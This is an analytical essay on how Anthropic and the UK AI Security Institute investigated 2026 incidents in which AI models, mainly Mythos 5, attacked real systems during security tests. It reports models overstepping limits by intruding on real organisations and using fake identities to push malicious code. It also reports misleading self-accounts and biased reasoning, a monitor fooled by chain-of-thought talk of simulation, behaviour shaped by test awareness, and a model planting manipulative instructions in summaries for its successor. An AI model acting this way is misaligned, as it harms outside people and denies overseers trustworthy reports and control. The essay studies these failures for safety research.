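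OpenAI has since made it easier to publish an incident without a finished explanation. Pearl (2026) reported in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI disclosed six new cases of misbehaviour in September 2026, under a policy of reporting them quickly whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" them. In one case, an unreleased model summarising its work during long tasks had inserted instructions in its summaries that could manipulate the instance that took over.

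## Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic reported and explained three incidents at the same time, whereas OpenAI's policy lets it report an incident before it can explain it. Anthropic revised its explanation about six weeks later. Its Claude models had been taking security tests that required them to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

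### What Anthropic concluded in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes incidents involving three different models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task, while an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves.

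According to this explanation, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic called the belief arguably reasonable, since Claude's instructions ruled out internet access and good security tests include realistic details.

The main evidence that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation was its chain of thought, where it repeatedly wrote that it was. But some of what the models wrote suggested otherwise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Anthropic reported all of this and said that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, but kept false belief as its main explanation.

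The operational failure was real, and Anthropic still thinks properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. Confirming that failure provided little evidence about the models, because a faulty test and a faulty model can both contribute to the same incident. Some coverage focused on the test, including *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026), which reported the next day that security experts saw better operational controls as the bigger lesson.

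Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, six days before it published. The affected organisations and other AI companies had good reason to want the facts quickly, but they didn't need to know what Claude had believed. Anthropic could have reported Claude's written statement that it was in a simulation and left open whether Claude believed it.

### The September revision

By 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as the operational one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal. Anthropic had not yet decided whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet.

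Anthropic published its full revision on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now described "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which it had examined less closely than the others.

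Much of the new evidence came from resampling the model's continuations, often after Anthropic's researchers had edited something it had just read or written. When a longer continuation needed responses from the outside world, another Claude model made them up. A language model then judged whether each continuation contained the action the researchers were studying.

Unlike asking a model why it did something, resampling doesn't depend on the model knowing the reason or reporting it honestly. But the edits have to be realistic, and everything the model did before the replay starts stays in the transcript, where it may encourage similar behaviour.

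### The same evidence in and out of context

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from its tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly said that the system was real at only three points, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%.

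Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the signs. The comparison alone doesn't show that the original's reasoning was biased, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly and nobody had asked the original. The original had also read that there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to interpret the same output differently.

Suppose these instructions made a simulation 1,000 times as probable as the real internet, and that each output was three times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, the odds would still favour a simulation by 333 to 1. After ten independent outputs, they would favour the real internet by:

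3¹⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 59 to 1

These numbers are invented, and outputs from the same network are not really independent. But the numbers show that someone weighing the evidence fairly could have started with the same belief as Mythos 5 and should then have become less confident that the environment was simulated.

Mythos 5 seems to have become more confident instead that its actions would not affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it carried out the plan, around action 1,400. After the harness later condensed the transcript for the second time, the figure rose to about 40%. The decline is better evidence of bias than the 79%, because it happened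 while signs of a real internet were accumulating.

Another useful control would be to show new copies the original instructions and a single output, without any of Mythos 5's earlier reasoning or actions. If they judged most outputs to be simulated, the instructions would explain much of the difference. If they still judged most of them real, the model's own earlier text would be the more likely cause.

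The gap was smaller for the research model. A separate copy judged 66% of the evidence to be real, while the original had judged 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because the original spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. In replays of this stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a rare outcome.

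### Changing what the models believed

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. The researchers went back to the point just before it committed to its plan and added cues that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that this was either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

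This counts against the July explanation, but less than the jump from 11% to 88% suggests, because a model can write that the internet may be real and still judge a simulation more likely. The realistic cues had a smaller effect when the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of continuations with the cues and 10% without them, and the error bars overlapped.

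The researchers then inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 never took that route again, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The July explanation was partly right, because Mythos 5's beliefs about what was real did affect its behaviour. But the model stopped only when it had no doubt left. A person who ignores strong signs that they are harming strangers, and stops only when someone tells them outright, is reckless even if they sincerely think the harm is unlikely.

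Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation. When the researchers paused its transcript and asked, it said the target was a real company in 89% of answers, and that it had permission to access the system in 75%. They could therefore test the two beliefs separately:

| Change to Opus 4.7's transcript | Continuations that acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
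| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but the notice made a large one. Most of the remaining 23% only read information. The operator's note is weaker evidence of why Opus 4.7 had attacked, because a direct order should stop an obedient model whatever it had believed. The clearer shutdown instructions raised the same difficulty.

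Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission doesn't excuse it, because it questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

Another experiment tested how long the effect of a warning lasts. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

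Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it contributed to the biased reading of evidence. But an instruction might have less effect the further back it is, regardless of what comes in between. The researchers could test this by filling the three turns with unrelated reading instead of the model's continued attack. If the reminder weakened just as much, momentum would be the wrong explanation.

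### What a model's own account is worth

In July, Anthropic mistakenly treated a self-report as a record of belief. Its September report also uses self-reports, and they are still hard to interpret. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% when the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway.

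In 56% of the cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm, the follow-up question led it to assert that there was none. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. That is true if the model had a settled belief to report. A model without one might produce whatever answer fits the latest question, and Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers.

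Every time the questioner asked the research model whether its reasoning was biased, it agreed at least partly, but the question was leading. The questioner first told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. Models often agree with the people they are talking to, as GPT-4o did, so the researchers would need to make the same accusation about a transcript with balanced reasoning and see how often the model still agreed.

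Research had already given reasons to be careful with chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a hint added to a test question had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

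Other work from that year was more encouraging. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argued that a hint is too easy a test, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. A model has to work through a hard problem in text, and then it struggles to hide what it is doing. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought. They also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without saying so. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but in August 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. It did not connect those runs to the incidents.

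A model needs written reasoning for a hard task such as a long attack, and Claude's transcripts did reveal its plans. But a model may record its plan faithfully and still misjudge the evidence. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. The talk of a simulation in the chain of thought had persuaded the monitor, much as it had persuaded Anthropic in July.

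With the research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident only when it could read the chain of thought, where the model had written about the harm it was causing. Removing the chain of thought from every review would therefore expose some incidents but hide others. Checking each transcript with and without it would have caught both incidents.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models' internal activity did not match the text they produced. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair to make the rebuilt activations match the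 originals.

Leaving something important out of a description would make the activations harder to reconstruct, so training should favor informative descriptions. But training doesn't directly reward true statements, so descriptions can include invented details that don't make the reconstruction worse. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer researchers examine. The descriptions can still provide useful leads. In one benchmark, AI agents that used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed agents that used other methods.

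The other tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large body of text. A close match with the average for "perhaps" suggests uncertainty, even if the model never writes the word.

Both tools gave weak results. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real when the surrounding text did not. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

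The 19% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was looking at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one. The autoencoder might have added "real" because payment pages usually are. Researchers could check this by running the autoencoder on tests that Mythos 5 correctly called simulated. If "real" appeared in 19% of those descriptions too, the original figure would not be evidence of hidden doubt. Random networks provided the same kind of baseline for probes.

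Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may be benign and only restate the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have carried on afterwards.

Anthropic compared two groups of answers from the research model. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway, and the tool reliably indicated rationalisation in 10 of them. The tool did so in none of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so the benign reading predicts the same result. A better comparison would use answers in which a model gives good reasons for continuing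 with a harmless task.

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The evidence gives little reason to conclude that Mythos 5 secretly knew better, rather than that it misread the evidence it had.

### The model that stopped by itself

Only the research model, the newest of the three, recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped without being told to. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

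In July, the researchers saw the model back off but did not realise that this was rare. When they later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

The July reading had some basis, since a single stop is about 17 times as probable from a model that stops 95% of the time as from one that stops 5.5% of the time (0.95 / 0.055). But Anthropic had the model and the transcript, so it could have rerun the model from that point before treating the stop as encouraging.

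The 5.5% also leaves open what would have happened later in the run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 200 actions would be:

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

If it made the same mistake for the same reason each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely.

In further replays, the model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Text in a model's chain of thought can therefore influence what it does next, at least when researchers put it there. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, by contrast, removing models' remarks about survival had almost no effect.

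The research model also behaved better when the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. Its original target had gone offline, which made the task impossible. In replays that started around the time the target disappeared, the model gave up every time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up 40% of the time. This supports part of the July diagnosis, because a better-designed test would probably have prevented the attack without any change to the model.

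In later tests, more advanced models did not steadily behave better. Anthropic built a simulated security test with no permitted solution and used an automated auditor to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7, 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

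### How secure the new diagnosis is

Recklessness is the better supported of the two faults. Mythos 5 went ahead after writing that its target might be real, and Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking whether it had permission. The term describes what the models did and implies little about why they did it.

The diagnosis of biased reasoning is the stronger claim that a tendency to carry on with the task distorted how the models interpreted the evidence. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 adopted the simulation explanation early and then stayed consistent with its own text, regardless of how this affected the task. Both accounts predict that its doubts would fade and that fresh copies of the model would disagree with it.

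An experiment could distinguish these two explanations. Researchers could take a model that had already written that it was in a simulation and give it a harmless task that it could continue only if the internet were real, such as listing working public websites. If the task affects how the model interprets the evidence, the model should start to conclude that the internet is real. If the model is only staying consistent with what it wrote earlier, it should keep calling the internet simulated.

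One result supports the view that the task influenced the model's behaviour. When the researchers showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone, but it always began looking for simulated targets instead of giving up.

Anthropic's measurements also count against biased reasoning as the main cause. Anthropic scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on twelve scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and clearly better than Opus 4.6, yet it was about four times as likely as either to do severe harm in the simulated security test. If biased reasoning were the main cause, Mythos 5 should have had the worst score. Greater persistence or ability may have mattered more, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios differed from the security test and language models did the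 scoring.

Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. In Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, whereas they should have become more common if training had been rewarding them. The company suspects that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, explains much of the difference between models in how readily they cross boundaries. One reason for this suspicion is that a model it had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, while its released models did not.

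Anthropic now regards one decision as a mistake. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it released a version trained without them. It did so partly because employees found the released version more usable and partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy.

To see what such exercises do, the researchers returned to a checkpoint, a saved copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, and trained it with a wider set of them. The average scores for biased reasoning were:

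| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Trained further with more of the exercises | 2.8 |
| Released version | 4.1 |

This experiment is the best evidence about training because the researchers changed the training itself. It shows that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but not that leaving them out created it, since the score was already 5.2 before the two versions separated and then fell in both. The experiment also used a broader set of exercises than the early ones Anthropic had dropped, so keeping the early ones might have helped less.

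Anthropic was investigating its own models and decisions, so an outside check would be valuable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, wants independent researchers to run the models, search the training data, interview staff and, ideally, see how behaviour changes when parts of the training data are removed. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from several companies acting against their users' intentions, which makes it less likely that one faulty test environment explains all of this behaviour. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, where the internet access was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

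In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. A METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), doesn't settle whether the new diagnosis is right. It relied entirely on an internal Anthropic report from August, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though they say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

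Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript. Outside researchers can use it to check how the company classified the model's statements, or show the same evidence to other models, but they would need access to Mythos 5 itself to repeat the resampling.

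## Two investigations of the UK AI Security Institute incident

In the same month that Anthropic reported its three incidents, Mythos 5 also targeted a real person during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Again the model wrote that its target was simulated. AISI did not adopt this as its explanation. Both AISI and Anthropic ran experiments to test it before publishing separate analyses on 23 October 2026.

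### What AISI left open

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises on simulated networks. It left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

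AISI wrote that its analysis presented "a mixed picture" of what the agent, Mythos 5, had believed. Its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so AISI could easily have concluded that it took them for characters in the exercise. Anthropic had accepted an explanation of this kind for its own incidents five days earlier. AISI was also under pressure to publish quickly, but it reported what had happened without settling why.

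AISI was more willing to name other causes, including a mistake of its own. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, which left the agent with no permitted way to succeed. But AISI noted that this could not be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty instructions. A belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain these attempts, because the exercise's own rules prohibited them.

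### Editing the model's notes

When a long task produces more text than a model can process at once, the model usually summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. For an experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's main report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries, from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, as if the model had learned something different earlier.

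They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included the facts that an account was much older than the exercise and that Mythos 5 had found it only through a keyword search. Others were explicit statements that the maintainer was out of scope or that the attack would affect real people.

The researchers gave the model each edited summary and let it resume its task for up to 50 turns, while a second model invented the outside world's responses. Separately, they gave the first model the same summaries and asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

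After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (If it really stopped 11% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 25 runs, so "always" would be too strong.)

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that changed its mind should also have changed what it did. The direct questions make this a good test. Without them, someone could object that the model had overlooked a few new lines in a long summary, but its answers show that it could use them. False belief may still have contributed to the original attack, but it can't be the full explanation if the model attacks just as often when it gives the correct answer about harm.

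Mythos 5 may have judged that it was hurting someone only when it was asked, so the evidence does not establish that it knew this and carried on regardless. Someone who texts while driving will agree that it is dangerous if a passenger asks, but may not have thought about it until then. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

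To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers could ask Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person, leave its answer in the transcript, and then let it continue. Attacks should become much rarer if it had failed to consider the harm, but continue at nearly the same rate if it had considered the harm and given it too little weight.

The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainers were real and told the model to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. As with the operator's note in Anthropic's experiments, the other 22 runs are weak evidence of what the model believed.

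The summaries were the model's own notes, and even after the edits they still listed parts of the attack among the next steps. The model may therefore have continued the attack partly because it was following a written plan. Deleting the plan while keeping the clarifications would show how much the plan contributed.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same comparison on six other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap between words and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in the others. The question about harming a real person may be leading, so the evidence against false belief is weaker for those other models.

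### Reasons that fit either explanation

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons for thinking the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of justification, from all the models they questioned, that they judged clearly invalid. Several are good examples of evidence that doesn't discriminate:

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | What is wrong with it |
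|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree about the dates | 1% | Agreement is more likely on the real internet |

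The third row is the clearest case. A search for projects on a theme returns projects on that theme whether or not anyone planted them, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. In the last row the ratio is below 1, so the model had counted evidence for a real internet as evidence against one.

Mythos 5 inferred from the assistant file that an AI agent ran the project. Järviniemi and colleagues object that a human who uses an assistant would have the same file, so it can't distinguish a human from an AI agent. I think the file is still weak evidence, because some human developers don't use assistants. Suppose that 90% of planted projects and 45% of comparable human ones would contain such a file (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 2.

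In 83% of answers, the model made things worse by also citing the maintainer's profile, which mentioned AI coding tools. Someone who uses an assistant is likely both to have the file and to mention the tools, so the profile adds very little once the file is known. Multiplying the odds by 2 again would give 4 to 1, but the evidence supports little more than 2 to 1. A long list of such reasons can seem like overwhelming evidence even when most of them repeat one fact.

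All 15 types supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as a sign of "motivated reasoning" (Anthropic calls it biased reasoning), because ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because the maintainer was real. A model that reached the right conclusion had plenty of good evidence to cite and little need for bad arguments, so most of the bad arguments would have supported the wrong conclusion anyway. The fairer test is the one suggested for Anthropic's diagnosis, which gives the model a task it can continue only if the internet is real.

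Two other results support the diagnosis better. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models that had the same facts, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid reasons. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those runs and judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and favoured a link in 1.

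So the model's stated belief moved in the opposite direction from the evidence. That belief looks more like a product of the attack than its cause. Anthropic had seen doubt fade in the same way in its own Mythos 5 incident. A rival explanation for both cases is that a model may stay consistent with what it has already written and done.

A further experiment fits poorly with the idea that Mythos 5 bends its reasoning to finish its task. The researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back, so the task was now to find out the truth. Mythos 5 still concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded that the person was real. Mythos 5 may tend to call things simulated in general, or it may have expected to return to the attack. The result is hard to weigh in any case, because the investigation itself took place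 in a simulation, so "simulated" was not an unreasonable answer.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them complete tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect, since they had no access to the training. Anthropic, which did have access, reported in September that biased reasoning became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which counts somewhat against the idea.

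### Anthropic's replays of the same attack

Anthropic analysed the same transcript by replaying it from different points without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the main results:

| Where the replay started | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, before the attack | Added the thought that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
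| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Showed that it was dealing with real developers | Stopped in 5% |

The two investigations agree that showing Mythos 5 that its target was real rarely stopped an attack in progress. AISI's finding that 16 edits made no difference is more comparable to Anthropic's later replays than to the drop from 83% to 13%, because AISI's summary came from a point at which Mythos 5 had already posted a booby-trapped bug report on the project.

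Anthropic suggests that the attack had "momentum", as it had in September. The table doesn't quite establish this, because Anthropic changed different things at different points. Early on, it added a thought about harm to the model's reasoning, and later it changed the evidence the model saw. A thought about harm might stop an attack at any stage, and evidence alone might do little even at the start. Making both edits at both points would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the edit.

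The early result also bears on whether Mythos 5 ignored the harm or never considered it. If adding one thought about harm prevents most attacks, failing to consider harm was probably an important part of the problem. But researchers wrote that thought, and a model may act on it as a decision it has already made, without weighing the harm.

Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That label would fit poorly if Mythos 5 had believed it was deceiving characters in a game, so Anthropic was no longer relying on the model's statements about what was real.

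The two investigations used different edits and different starting points, so their agreement is some evidence for their shared conclusions. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams, because the two teams discussed their findings with each other. Both also used Claude models to simulate the outside world's responses and language models to classify what Mythos 5 did. A mistake in how the classifying models judged an attack could have affected both sets of results.

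### One hundred simulated exercises

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and the researchers measured how often a model went on to attack someone outside the exercise. They tested eight models, with between 200 and 500 runs each:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
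|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it would be wrong or out of scope. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might well attack. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

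Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked here, but in the replay, when AISI gave them Mythos 5's summary of an attack it had already started, they frequently continued it. This fits the idea of momentum. It also means that a model's low score on exercises that begin before any attack may be a poor guide to what it would do if it took over an attack already under way.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool responses were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for most other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main results on the replayed incident and put its figures in an appendix. This was sensible, because the replay was meant to show how a model treats a person it has reason to think is real. A gap between GPT-6 Astra's words and actions would mean something different if the model had detected that nobody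 was there.

They kept GPT-6 Astra in the 100 exercises, where its 32% is hard to interpret because the model may have believed, correctly, that the target was simulated. Its attacks broke the rules of the exercise in any case, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made this claim when it was false, and OpenAI has reported that models raised the idea in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. The recommendation is a sound precaution, and investigators can follow it without knowing what the model believed.

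### Better training or better recognition of tests

Both investigations found that newer Anthropic models behaved much better. According to Bot Mutiny, none of the newer models in Anthropic's replays, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, launched the attack more than 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed. In September, Anthropic had given the same explanation for the decline in biased reasoning across its models and supported it with an experiment on a half-trained copy of Mythos 5.

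AISI proposes a rival explanation, that the newer models behaved well because they more often recognised that their conduct was being tested. A model that thinks it is in an alignment test has a reason to hold back, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that its surroundings were fake may have the opposite effect, since a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

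Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Their manual reading of transcripts also suggested that this suspicion partly explained why Opus 5.5 did so well in the replayed incident.

The figures from the 100 exercises put a limit on this rival explanation. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better aligned than Mythos 5, and attacks 60% of the time unless it recognises the test, in which case it never attacks. To end up with an overall rate of 0.3%, the share of runs in which it failed to recognise the test would have to be:

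0.3% / 60% = 0.5%

The model would therefore have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. Opus 5, with an overall rate of 1%, would have to do so in about 98%. Unless recognition was that common, something else must have improved as well. The calculation is rough, since the scenarios most likely to lead a model to attack may also be the ones it is most likely to recognise as tests. A mixture of the two explanations remains quite possible.

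Models may also recognise a test without writing it down, so counting the suspicions in the chain of thought can't rule out the 99.5% figure. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was a test of alignment, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. Either the model had noticed more than it wrote, or the question made it think of the answer. The same uncertainty applies to its answers to AISI's questions about harm.

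Internal measurements could help. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's general behaviour audits, its internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from different tests than AISI's exercises, so they don't show how often those models recognised the exercises, but they are all far below 99.5%. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but says little or nothing about how much it changes the model's behaviour.

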